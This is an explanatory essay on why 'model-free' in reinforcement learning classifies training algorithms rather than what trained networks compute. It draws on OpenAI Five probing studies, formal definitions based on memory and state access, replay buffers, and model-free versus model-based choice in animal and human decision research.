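# Why "model-free" names a learning algorithm and not what a trained network computes

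## What is trained and what the trained network does

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Researchers sort its algorithms into two families. Model-based algorithms use a model of the environment, either given or learned, that predicts which state will follow an action. Model-free algorithms adjust behaviour directly from the states and rewards the agent has encountered, without building or using such a model. Both names describe training procedures, but people also apply them to what the training produces, as in "a model-free network".

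OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, shows how the label "model-free" can mislead. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters fight over each other's bases in matches of about forty minutes. OpenAI Five controls each character with an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that carries a memory, called its hidden state, from one moment to the next. OpenAI trained these networks through self-play with a scaled-up version of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method and therefore model-free. Someone who takes that label as a description of the network will conclude that OpenAI Five has no model and so can only react, without foreseeing consequences.

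In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) write that model-free agents in general react "without anticipatory modelling" and that the process of choosing an action is "one of looking up". They argue that these agents can still act with intent. Introductory material makes it easy to infer that an agent without a model cannot think ahead at all. OpenAI's *Kinds of RL Algorithms*, a 2018 guide for newcomers, separates model-free from model-based algorithms by whether the agent has or learns a model, and gives as the main advantage of a model that it lets the agent "plan by thinking ahead".

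Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, found that they could predict events such as the destruction of a tower from the network's hidden state 30 to 90 seconds in advance. It is therefore a mistake to infer that a network has no model because its training algorithm was model-free, and explaining the mistake requires a few definitions.

### Basic terms

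Theorists usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process. It consists of states s, actions a, a reward function R(s,a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a transition model P(s′|s,a), which gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

A policy π(a|s) is a rule that maps what the agent observes to its actions, possibly with some randomness. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Discounting makes a reward worth more when the agent reaches it sooner. In an example from Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs fifteen steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs seventeen.

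Two value functions summarise the future under a policy. V(s) is the expected return from state s. Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. For the best possible policy, Q satisfies the Bellman equation, which ties the value of one step to the values available at the next:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′)

Here the sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The equation includes the transition model P. In a small environment, anyone who has P and R can compute the solution to the equation without taking any actions. Reinforcement learning mostly deals with cases where the agent does not have them.

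### Two update rules without a transition model

Q-learning replaces the missing P with samples. The agent takes action a in state s, and the environment returns a reward r and a next state s′. The algorithm then moves its estimate a fraction η of the way towards the value that this one transition suggests:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The update replaces the sum over possible next states with the one next state that occurred. Over many visits, these samples average out to the expectation in the Bellman equation. If Q is a table, the estimates provably converge to the optimal values, provided the agent keeps trying every state-action pair and the learning rate η shrinks at a suitable pace.

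Policy gradient methods adjust the parameters θ of the policy itself, in the direction that raises the expected return. Here P drops out by algebra. The probability of a whole trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions, is a product:

p(τ) = p(s₁) Πₖ P(sₖ₊₁|sₖ,aₖ) π(aₖ|sₖ; θ)

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum of three parts: one for the starting state, one for the transitions and one for the policy. Only the policy's part contains θ, so the other two vanish when one differentiates with respect to θ. What remains gives the basic policy gradient algorithm, REINFORCE:

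θ ← θ + η Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹ Gₖ ∇ log π(aₖ|sₖ; θ)

Gₖ is the discounted return from step k onwards. The update makes actions more likely when high returns followed them. PPO is a more stable algorithm derived from this rule, and it also uses no transition model.

The environment draws each next state from P, so information about the dynamics still reaches the parameters through the samples. But neither rule has a term that estimates or evaluates P.

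A simple model-based algorithm would instead use the same experience to estimate P and R. It would estimate P by counting how often action a in state s led to each next state and dividing by the number of attempts, estimate R in the same way, and then solve the Bellman equation using these estimates. Murphy describes the general pattern as learning the transition and reward functions, then computing a policy by dynamic programming or lookahead search, often alternating between the two phases. The estimate of P is a separate object that the programmer can print and check. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) remark in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that the designers of model-based systems decide where the model is, and that there is "no mystery involved".

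### The same rule in a table and in a network

Murphy works through Q-learning in a very small gridworld, a corridor of three squares, S1 to S3 from top to bottom, with an exit at each end. Only the bottom exit pays, and it pays 1. The agent can move up or down. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and η is 1, so that each update simply overwrites the old number. In one run the values for moving down develop like this:

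| After episode | S1, down | S2, down | S3, down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

After one more episode the values for moving up have settled too, and the whole agent is a table of six numbers. To act in S2, it reads two of them, 0.73 for up and 0.9 for down, and picks the action with the larger value, with no other computation between observation and action. For a table, whether training used a transition model and whether the trained agent computes with one have the same answer. Ashton and Franklin's phrase about looking up fits this agent exactly, and reading "model-free" as a description of it is harmless.

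Now put a recurrent network with weights w in place of the table and keep the rule. The update becomes

w ← w + η [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′; w) − Q(s,a; w) ] ∇Q(s,a; w)

The term in brackets is unchanged. If every state-action pair had its own weight, the gradient at the end of the formula would be 1 for the weight of the pair being updated and 0 for all the others, and the formula would reduce to the rule for the table. But a network shares its weights across all pairs and computes each value through many layers and, if it is recurrent, through repeated passes that carry a hidden state forward. Training scores only the final number and sets no condition on the steps that produce it.

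Suppose a slightly larger corridor has nine squares, the reward can lie on any of them, and the observation marks which one. A table needs an entry for every combination of reward square, position and action, 144 in all. If the reward never lies on square 7 during training, sixteen entries stay at 0 and the table is useless for that case. A network trained by the same rule could fail there too, having memorised the combinations it met. It could also have learned to subtract one position from the other and convert the distance into a value, which would work for square 7 as well. Or it could spread value outward from the marked square, one square further at each recurrent step, until it reaches the agent's position. This last network solves the Bellman equation internally, using information about which square leads to which, and most people would call that planning. A model-free algorithm could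 produce any of the three networks, and their outputs on the training cases could be identical.

Whether training ever finds such a procedure is an empirical question, but the safety literature has long discussed the possibility. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) suggested that Q-learning with a sufficiently expressive network could produce one, and cited experiments in which recurrent networks had learned optimisation algorithms. Engineers can also build a planner in by hand. OpenAI's guide describes agents whose policy contains a planning routine, while a standard model-free algorithm trains the policy's output. Like REINFORCE, the update rule for such an agent does not use P.

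Extra computing time can distinguish some networks from tables. A table gains nothing from it, because reading an entry twice gives the same number. In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez and colleagues (2019) gave an agent trained without a model additional computation before its first move in the puzzle game Sokoban, and it solved considerably more puzzles. "Looking up" is therefore a poor description of what the agent was doing, though the result does not establish that it was simulating moves, since extra steps could help in other ways.

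### Three senses of having a model

Because the training rule does not determine what the network computes, the question "does the network have a model?" needs to be more precise. It can mean three different things.

A **recoverable model** consists of dynamics that an outside observer can compute from the agent's policy or values. Even the six numbers from the three-square corridor are enough to recover one. For example, an observer who knows γ and the reward can work out where "down" leads from S2. The stored value for that move is 0.9, which equals γ times the best value in S3 (1). The same calculation for S1 or S2 gives a different number, so "down" must lead to S3. The table stores no transitions, so the observer has to compute them.

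Values for a single reward may not contain enough information to recover the dynamics. If the reward is on square 5 of the nine-square corridor, squares 4 and 6 are equally good places to be, so the value of moving down from square 3 fits either as the destination. Values for a second reward, on square 9, distinguish the two because square 6 is closer to it than square 4 is. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of reasoning into a general method. In FourRooms, a standard gridworld, the method recovered the dynamics almost perfectly from the Q-values of trained agents, using 1 goal when moves were deterministic, 4 when wind disturbed them and 20 when the agent could be teleported at random.

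A **represented model** is information about the dynamics that can be read from the network's activations or weights. Researchers usually look for it by training a probe, a small separate function that predicts some fact about the environment from the activations. Li and colleagues insist that the probe be simple, since a powerful one could compute the fact itself. They also require that an equally simple function could not predict the same fact directly from the input. They argue that accurate behaviour is not enough, because a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and calling that table a model of the game would not be useful.

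OpenAI Five is a plausible example. Raiman and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, on the LSTM's hidden state to output a number close to 1 when an event was imminent and closer to 0 the further off it was. In tests on 1,000 self-play games, the probes predicted events further ahead when given hidden states from later stages of training, even though OpenAI Five's training propagated errors back through only 2.1 seconds of play. This evidence is limited because the probes had several layers and the paper does not compare them with probes trained on the raw observations. The events they predict also depend on what the team will do, not only on how the game works, so the hidden state may hold something closer to an intention than to P(s′|s,a).

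A **used model** is a represented model that causally affects which action the network chooses. Raiman and colleagues describe their findings as evidence of planning, but a successful probe cannot establish planning, because a network may contain information that its later computation never uses. Testing for use requires an intervention. In the corridor, a researcher could overwrite the part of the hidden state that encodes the reward's position, leave the observation unchanged, and see whether the agent turns round. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) set a demanding standard of this sort for an agent trained on Sokoban, which must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts.

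These three do not form a single scale. The table has a recoverable model that it never uses. The opposite can also happen, as *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) acknowledges. Its method recovers dynamics from an agent's policy alone, and it works only for sufficiently competent agents. The method could fail on an agent that had learned a good model but planned badly with it, while a probe of the agent's activations might still find the model.

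### Four views of the label

Disputes about "model-free" often come down to which of these things the speaker has in mind. Four views recur in the literature.

- **The label classifies learning algorithms.** It records that training used no transition model, and leaves open what the trained network computes.
- **The label describes how decisions are made.** *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) speaks of "model-free control" when a policy does not consult a world model while acting, even if it learned from trajectories that a world model had generated.
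- **The categories form a range.** Some methods learn more about the future than a single value and less than a full transition model, and belong somewhere in between.
- **Capable agents encode a model however they were trained.** Letcher and colleagues take their theorems to challenge the traditional separation of the two paradigms, at least for agents trained on a rich enough set of goals.

The first two views classify a policy differently if it is trained inside a learned simulator and then deployed without it, because its training was model-based but its control is model-free. An auxiliary prediction loss, an extra training objective that has the network predict something about the future besides the return, blurs the boundary, since the network learns about dynamics but may never plan with what it learned. Agents trained on reward alone are the hardest test of the claim that capable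 agents encode a model, and the answer may depend on whether "encode" means recoverable, represented or used. The views also disagree about the reverse case, in which an algorithm learns an explicit model that is accurate only for the values and policies encountered in training. The resulting agent is model-based by its training procedure, yet it may predict the consequences of an unfamiliar action no better than an agent that never had a model.

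## The view that the label classifies learning algorithms

Q-learning fills in the table for Murphy's three-square corridor by trial and error. Someone who already knows where each move leads could get the same six numbers by solving the Bellman equation on paper. Q-learning is model-free, and solving the equation from a known transition model is model-based. Since both methods produce the same table, "model-free" can only describe the method used to fill it in.

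The same argument applies to networks, since two networks with the same architecture and weights behave identically whatever procedure set the weights. Anyone can also check whether an algorithm is model-free by reading the training code, before training starts and without understanding the resulting network. The classification is useful too, because theorists have proved results about how much memory, computation and data model-free and model-based algorithms need.

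### History of the term

By the mid-1990s researchers described one family as learning a controller without learning a model, and the other as learning a model first and deriving a controller from it. Control engineers similarly distinguished direct from indirect adaptive control. Some algorithms did both. Dyna, which Sutton introduced in 1990, used each real transition to update both the agent's values and a model, which then supplied simulated transitions for further value updates.

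Chapter 8 of the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2nd ed., 2018), classifies methods as model-based if they require a model and model-free if they can do without one. It adds that model-based methods rely mainly on planning and model-free methods mainly on learning. McGill University's lecture slides *Model-Based RL* (2026), which draw on the book, present the same contrast as two uses of real experience, which can improve a model or directly improve the value function and policy. Neuroscientists also use both terms, but for ways people and animals make decisions.

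Chapter 8 defines a model broadly, as anything an agent "can use to predict" how the environment will respond to its actions. A trained recurrent network could well contain such a model. Its training can still be called model-free, because a method can start without a model and produce one. Many definitions allow for this with the word "explicit". The textbook chapter *Model-Free Methods* says that such methods do not require "explicit representations" of transitions and rewards, and *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) defines them as updating values or policies "without explicitly modeling the environment".

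### A definition by memory

"Explicit" is hard to turn into a formal condition. Strehl, Li and colleagues (2006), in *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, concede that it is "difficult to articulate a hard and fast rule" dividing the two families. Their intuition is that model-based algorithms keep some information about transitions while they learn, and model-free algorithms keep only information about values. Their formal definition instead uses memory. An algorithm is model-free if its memory is always o(S²A), where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. This means that its memory, as a fraction of S²A, shrinks towards zero as the environment grows.

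A full transition model has size S²A because it needs one probability for every combination of state, action and next state. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is 10 million probabilities. A table of Q-values needs one number per state-action pair, or 10,000. Delayed Q-learning, the algorithm that Strehl and colleagues propose, stores four numbers and a yes/no flag for each pair. That is about 50,000 entries, or 0.5% of the size of the model. With 2,000 states and the same 10 actions, the share falls to 0.25%.

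Delayed Q-learning starts with every estimate at the highest value that any state could have, and always takes the action with the highest estimate. It waits until it has tried an action in a state m times, averages the m values that those samples suggest, and lowers the estimate only if the average is clearly below it. Actions it has rarely tried keep their high initial values, so it tries them. Strehl and colleagues proved that the number of steps on which this agent acts noticeably worse than optimally grows roughly with SA. The best earlier guarantees, all for model-based algorithms, grew with S²A. If we ignore the factors for accuracy and discounting, the two bounds in the example are 10,000 and 10 million steps.

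The proof settled an open question by showing that learning to act well can take less experience than estimating the dynamics. The algorithm's success cannot depend on a hidden transition model, because the memory limit leaves it too little storage for an arbitrary one.

But many environments have dynamics that are far from arbitrary. If the dynamics are deterministic, a list with one next state per state-action pair describes them completely. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the list has 10,000 entries. An algorithm that assumes deterministic dynamics, stores this list and plans with it uses only o(S²A) memory, so it is model-free by the memory definition, even though it uses an explicit model at every step.

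Theorists have kept the criterion anyway, since it matches the algorithms they usually study. Jin and colleagues compare algorithms for environments with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, and list memory of order S²AH for the model-based ones and SAH for Q-learning. They also show that Q-learning can need nearly as little data as model-based algorithms. Their version adds a bonus to the value of actions it has seldom tried. In long runs its regret, the reward it loses compared with acting optimally throughout, is within a factor of about √H of the best that any algorithm could guarantee, which is a factor of 10 for episodes of 100 steps. Q-learning that explores by occasionally taking random actions can need exponentially many episodes. So when values are stored in a table, some of Q-learning's reputation for wasting data is due to how it explores and not to its lack of a model.

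In their November 2026 monograph, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues still use memory to distinguish model-free from model-based algorithms. They call an algorithm model-free if it needs substantially less space than the full model would, "irrespective of the number of samples collected". They report that model-based algorithms can achieve the best possible data efficiency whether the agent queries a simulator, interacts live or learns from a fixed dataset. Standard versions of Q-learning are less efficient in some regimes, and nobody knows whether a model-free algorithm could match the model-based ones in every regime while still using less memory.

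These results are about environments with few enough states to list. A black-and-white image of only 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible forms, or about 10³⁰. If each is a state, S² is about 10⁶⁰, far more than the memory of any program that fits on a computer. The memory definition would therefore make practically everything in deep reinforcement learning model-free, including programs that train a large neural network as an explicit simulator and plan with it.

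### A definition by access to states

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, make much the same complaint and propose a definition that does not depend on counting states. It restricts the form in which information about a state reaches the learning algorithm. Let G be a set of candidate functions, each of which assigns a number g(x,a) to every state x and action a. They could be Q-functions, policies or both. The profile of a state is the list of all these numbers:

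Φ(x) = [ g(x,a) for every g in G and every action a ]

When G consists of Q-functions, this is the Q-profile. An algorithm is "model-free using G" if it has access only to Φ(x), never to x itself. Suppose a robot with two possible actions takes camera images, and G contains three Q-functions. The algorithm then receives each image as six numbers. If an image of a door and an image of a window produce the same six numbers, the algorithm cannot distinguish the images or learn which one follows the other.

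Q-learning fits this definition because its update uses only Q-values, rewards and actions. Policy gradient methods are a less obvious fit because they need the gradient of log π with respect to the parameters θ. Sun and colleagues get this gradient from the profile too. Let G contain the functions for every setting of θ. The profile of x then includes the output at the current θ and the outputs with one parameter raised or lowered by a small δ. The difference between those last two outputs, divided by 2δ, approximates the derivative to any desired accuracy if δ is small enough. Repeating this for each parameter gives the whole gradient without access to x itself.

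The restriction disappears with a fully expressive table, which can hold any Q-function, so G contains every possible function of state and action. For each state, G then includes a function that equals 1 in that state and 0 in all others. The algorithm can identify its state by checking which of these functions equals 1. It could then count transitions, build a complete P, and still be classed as model-free. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that, in the tabular case, their definition leaves no difference in information between model-free and model-based algorithms.

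A large neural network is probably closer to the table than to the robot's three Q-functions. It can express many functions that respond to fine details of an image, so a profile built from all the functions it can express would reveal most of the image. If so, the definition barely restricts deep Q-learning.

But with a small G, the restriction can make learning much harder. Sun and colleagues prove this with a family of environments that work like combination locks. The agent makes d binary choices in a row, and the state records them. At the end, the environment compares the choices with a secret sequence and marks each wrong one with the symbol 2. The agent receives a reward of 1 if no choice is marked and 0 otherwise. The environments share a reward function and differ only in the secret sequence.

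A learner that has the rules of these locks and can read the final state needs one failed attempt, because the marks show which choices were wrong and each choice has only two options. If G contains only the optimal Q-functions and policies for the locks in the family, every Q-function in G equals the reward in the final state, so the profile is all ones or all zeros. A model-free learner can then detect that it failed but not where, and has to try one sequence after another. With d = 20 there are 1,048,576 sequences, and it would try about half of them on average.

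The general theorem concerns episodes of H steps. A model-based algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy after a number of episodes polynomial in H. For any model-free algorithm whose number of episodes grows more slowly than 2ᴴ, there is an environment in the family where, with probability at least one third, the algorithm ends up with a policy worth at least half a point less than the best one.

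Sun and colleagues attach two caveats. The first is about realizability, the assumption that the right answer is among the candidates. The model-based learner starts with a set of models that includes the true one, and the model-free learner starts with a set of functions that includes the optimal Q-function. The model-based assumption is stronger, because anyone who has the set of models can solve each of them to get the set of Q-functions, while the reverse is not generally possible. In practice, satisfying the stronger assumption usually requires a more powerful function approximator.

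The result also depends heavily on G. Sun and colleagues add Q-functions for made-up rewards, each of which depends on a single position in the final state. For d = 20, this makes the set of models behind G 61 times as large. The profile then reveals every position, and a few attempts are enough. The exponential gap therefore comes from combining restricted access with the smallest possible set of candidates, and model-free learning in general need not have it.

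### What the definitions leave open

Both definitions classify learning algorithms, and neither restricts what the learned function computes. In the combination lock example, each Q-function in G is the solution of a complete model of one lock, so planning produced every candidate, but an algorithm that picks among them is still model-free. The definition treats a candidate g only as a mapping from inputs to numbers, so the algorithm would be model-free whether g read its answers from a table or ran a new simulation of the lock each time.

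The memory definition leaves the same gap, because it counts stored numbers and not the operations a network performs with them. The recurrent network that plans its way through the nine-square corridor could do so with a small set of weights reused at every step, and the algorithm that trained it could satisfy both definitions.

### Replay buffers

Experience replay is the hardest case for drawing a sharp line between model-free and model-based algorithms. An agent with experience replay stores its past transitions (state, action, reward and next state) in a buffer and later draws on them for additional updates. DQN, which combined Q-learning with a deep network and learned to play Atari games, uses experience replay, and most people would call it a typical model-free algorithm.

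Vanseijen and Sutton (2015), in *A Deeper Look at Planning as Learning from Replay*, observe that one can view the stored experience as a model, or view replay as a way to avoid using a model. They also prove that in one setting a model-based method and a model-free method with replay produce exactly the same sequence of value functions.

Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, fit DQN into a template for model-based learning. An algorithm in this template alternates between acting in the environment, updating a model, and taking some number of planning steps, in which the model supplies transitions for further updates to the agent. With zero planning steps, the algorithm is model-free. DQN fits the template with more than zero planning steps if its replay buffer counts as a model, which DQN updates by storing transitions and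 queries by drawing them. Replay also meets the paper's definition of planning, which is using extra computation, without new data, to improve predictions or behaviour.

Their experiments suggest that the resemblance is more than verbal. In a small gridworld, they compared Q-learning with replay to Dyna-Q, which used a learned neural network as its model. Both agents benefited similarly from more updates per real step. On Atari, a refined version of DQN called Rainbow scored higher than a recent model-based agent, with less experience and less computation. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected something like this because a model that only generates transitions from states the agent has already visited can at best reproduce what the replay buffer contains, and an imperfect model will add errors.

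But a replay buffer cannot supply the outcome of an action that the agent has never tried in a given state. In a gridworld with four rooms, van Hasselt and colleagues gave a Q-learning agent a learned model and let it search several moves ahead from its current state. Deeper searches helped it finish episodes in fewer steps. Replay can't easily do the same, because in a rich environment the agent's current state will rarely be in the buffer, and if it is, the buffer holds only what happened next on that occasion.

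The memory definition gives odd results for replay. In the environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions, a buffer that stores four numbers per transition reaches 10 million numbers, the size of the full model, after 2.5 million steps. An algorithm with an unlimited buffer is not model-free, because the buffer eventually outgrows any bound based on S and A, but the same algorithm with a buffer of fixed size is model-free, even though its update rule hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues add the condition that memory must stay small however many samples the agent collects, which excludes the unlimited buffer. *True Online TD-Replan(lambda) Achieving Planning through Replaying* (2025) describes a method with a parameter that sets how much of the agent's past it replays at every time step, from nothing to everything.

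It seems reasonable to keep calling DQN model-free, because its replay buffer only records samples and provides no probabilities for untried actions. This is partly a matter of convention, and the line between model-free and model-based algorithms is blurry here. But the dispute is entirely about training. After training, DQN chooses its actions with the network alone, so reclassifying replay as model-based would reveal nothing new about what the network computes. Replay therefore makes it harder to define model-free algorithms sharply, but it is not a problem for the view that the label classifies algorithms.

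### The cost of learning without a model

In *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) identify a disadvantage of model-free learning that is unrelated to exploration or memory for past transitions. An environment can have very simple rules and still have an optimal Q-function that is hard to represent.

Their introductory example is a string of n bits. At each step the agent picks two bits and flips them, and it receives a reward when all the bits are 0. A single action reaches the goal from 0110, but no sequence of actions reaches it from 0111, because flipping two bits never changes whether the number of ones is odd or even. The rules are simple, but knowing whether a state has any value requires knowing the parity of the whole string.

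Zhu and colleagues measure a function's complexity by the size of the logic circuit needed to compute it, where the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows. Such circuits can compute the transition and reward functions with a number of gates that grows only polynomially in n. A classic theorem of computer science implies that they cannot compute parity, and therefore the optimal Q-function, with so few gates.

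They prove the same separation for a broader class, in which a counter moves through the positions of a string and the agent decides at each one whether to flip the bit. The separation holds for any target string and any order of visiting the positions. It also holds with high probability when randomly chosen conditions determine whether the agent may flip a bit.

An algorithm needs a large set of candidate functions to learn a complicated one, and finding the right candidate generally takes more data when the set is larger. An algorithm that learns the simple rules and computes values from them can use a smaller set, but it has to do the computation. The model-free learner has a different problem with the combination locks. Its candidates include the right Q-function, but it lacks the information to pick it out.

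Zhu and colleagues also looked for the effect in five simulated robotics tasks. They trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, to approximate the transition function, the reward function and the optimal Q-function. The error was much larger for the Q-function in all five tasks. This is weaker evidence than the theorems, because the Q-function came from another learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, so the networks were trained to match an estimate that may have had its own irregularities. The error measure may also favour the transition function. It divides the error by the average squared size of the next state, so if the state changes little between time steps, a network could score well by mostly copying its input.

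The theorems apply only to circuits with a fixed number of layers, so they don't limit recurrent networks. A recurrent network could read the string one bit at a time and track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, which takes a single bit of memory. It could then identify the states from which the goal can't be reached without simulating any moves. Another network might represent the flipping rule and search for a route to the goal. Q-learning could produce either network, so a complicated Q-function is not evidence that the network that learned it plans.

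In other environments, the Q-function can be simpler than the model. If a robot is in a room with a television on, the picture on the screen is very hard to predict but doesn't affect which way the robot should turn. A model of everything the camera records would be enormous, while the Q-function could be simple. Sun and colleagues also mention that models can "waste effort on unimportant elements of the environment". Whether learning is harder with a model or without one depends on the environment and on what the model has to predict.

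## The view that the label describes how decisions are made

Neuroscientists and psychologists have no training code to inspect when they study a rat, so they apply the labels to its behaviour. They call a choice model-free if the rat consulted a stored value without working out what the action would lead to, and model-based if it predicted the consequences of its options and compared them. Because the label describes a decision, one animal can act in a model-free way at one moment and in a model-based way at the next.

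People also use both planning and habit. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2024) gives the example of someone who has just moved house. They can plan a new route home from work, but may take the familiar turn to the old address while talking to a friend.

### Habits and goal-directed actions

The distinction is older than reinforcement learning. Edward Thorndike thought that a reward strengthens the link between a stimulus and a response, and that the animal learns only this link. Edward Tolman argued that animals learn a map of their surroundings. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes classic evidence for Tolman's view. Rats first explored a maze with no reward in it. When experimenters later added a reward, these rats learned the way to it faster than rats that had never been in the maze.

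Later researchers looked for the same difference outside mazes. They call an action goal-directed if it depends on the animal's knowledge of its outcome and on whether the animal currently wants that outcome. A habit depends on neither. To tell them apart, experimenters train a rat to press a lever for food and then make it dislike the food, for instance by letting it eat and then injecting it with lithium chloride to make it feel ill. Finally, they bring back the lever but deliver no food, so the rat cannot learn during the test that pressing now produces something unpleasant.

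Rats with moderate training press much less often in this test, but rats with extensive training keep pressing for food they no longer want. Extensively trained rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum remain sensitive to the food's loss of value, and moderately trained rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex become insensitive to it. This suggests that the brain has two partly separate systems for choosing actions, and that each can take over from the other.

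### Two controllers

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) identified these systems with the two families of reinforcement learning algorithms. In their main example, a rat presses a lever to deliver food to a tray, then has to enter the tray to get it. A tree-search controller stores what each action leads to. To evaluate pressing, it follows the chain from the lever to the tray to the food, which is worth 1. A caching controller stores only the result, a value of 1 for pressing.

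If the food becomes worthless, tree search immediately gives pressing the lever a value of 0. The cached value stays at 1 until the rat presses it again and experiences the new outcome. The rat cannot correct the cached value by reasoning about it because, as Drummond and Niv point out, the value is a single sum of expected rewards, and the controller keeps no record of which outcomes contributed to it.

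In this account, each controller estimates the value of an action and how uncertain that estimate is, and the brain uses the less uncertain estimate. Tree search makes better use of scarce data, because a single observation immediately affects the value of every action that could lead to the same place. But each step of the search adds error, since an animal cannot examine every branch. Caching spreads new information slowly, from each state to the one before it, but looking up a stored value adds no error.

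In simulations, tree search controlled lever pressing early in training and the cache took over later. Entering the tray is one step closer to the food than pressing the lever and needs less search, so tree search kept control of it even after long training. Tree search also kept control of lever pressing when the animal had two actions that led to different foods, because the animal had less experience of each. Experiments with rats broadly show the same pattern, although Daw, Niv and Dayan consider the evidence about distance from the reward less persuasive than the rest.

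In one of these experiments, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever and then pull a chain for food. When tested after a full meal, the rats kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. On this account, control changed within a single sequence of actions, from model-free for pressing the lever to model-based for pulling the chain.

### The two-step task

Devaluation gives researchers one sudden change to study. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that distinguishes the two kinds of choice over many trials. Each trial has two steps:

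1. The participant chooses between two symbols, A and B. A usually leads to state a (70% of the time) and occasionally to state b (30%). B usually leads to b and occasionally to a.
2. In the state they reach, the participant chooses between two more symbols and receives either money or nothing.

The transition probabilities stay the same throughout, but the chances of winning money drift slowly, so participants have to keep learning. They know in advance that each of the symbols A and B leads mainly to one state, but have to find out which one.

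Suppose a participant chooses A, lands in b through a rare transition, and wins. A participant who repeats rewarded choices will choose A again, while one who uses the transition probabilities will switch to B, because B leads to b more often.

A simplified version with only one option in each of states a and b makes the calculation easy. All values start at 0.5, and each update moves a value halfway towards the outcome, which is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. After the rare transition and the win, a model-free learner raises the value of A to 0.75 and leaves B at 0.5. A model-based learner raises the value of state b to 0.75, leaves state a at 0.5, and computes:

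A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The same calculation for all four possible results of choosing A gives:

| Transition and outcome | Model-free values (A, B) | Next choice | Model-based values (A, B) | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, win | 0.75, 0.5 | A | 0.675, 0.575 | A |
| Common, no win | 0.25, 0.5 | B | 0.325, 0.425 | B |
| Rare, win | 0.75, 0.5 | A | 0.575, 0.675 | B |
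| Rare, no win | 0.25, 0.5 | B | 0.425, 0.325 | A |

The learners choose differently only after rare transitions. People's choices are noisy, so researchers compare how often people repeat their choice after each of the four results.

Daw, Gershman and colleagues tested 17 people for 201 trials each and found signs of both strategies. Winning made people more likely to repeat their choice, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. In a model that mixed the two kinds of value, the median weight was 61% on model-free values and 39% on model-based ones. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a more recent study of alcohol use disorder, used the same task and also found a mixture.

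More surprisingly, brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, which researchers had linked to model-free learning, reflected both model-free and model-based values. Daw, Gershman and colleagues suggest that a planner might help to train the habit system, which would store the planner's choices and later repeat them without planning. Such a habit would choose actions in a model-free way, even though a model had helped to train it.

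The opposite combination is also possible. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, describes an agent that learns the value V of each state with a model-free update. When it chooses, it uses a transition model to look one step ahead:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

An agent next to a cliff can avoid the edge without ever having stepped over it at that spot if its model includes the penalty of 100 for falling off. The agent uses the model to choose its actions, even though it learned its values through a model-free update.

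### Why this usage makes sense for brains

Researchers know a learning algorithm's update rule but not what it will produce, whereas in a brain even the update rule is a hypothesis. Recordings of dopamine neurons support the idea that the brain uses prediction errors similar to those in model-free algorithms, but they do not show how an animal made a particular choice. Devaluation experiments and the two-step task test this directly by examining how the animal uses what it has already learned.

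The neuroscientists' usage is therefore a reasonable way to describe a system whose training procedure nobody can inspect, not a misunderstanding of a term from computer science. It also concerns something people want to know about artificial networks, namely whether the networks predict consequences when they choose.

Behaviour is limited evidence about the process behind it. Eckstein, Wilbrecht and Collins (2021) point out in *What do reinforcement learning models measure?* that if an algorithm fits people's choices well, this shows only that they could have used it. Infinitely many other algorithms would fit equally well.

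### Habits that look like plans

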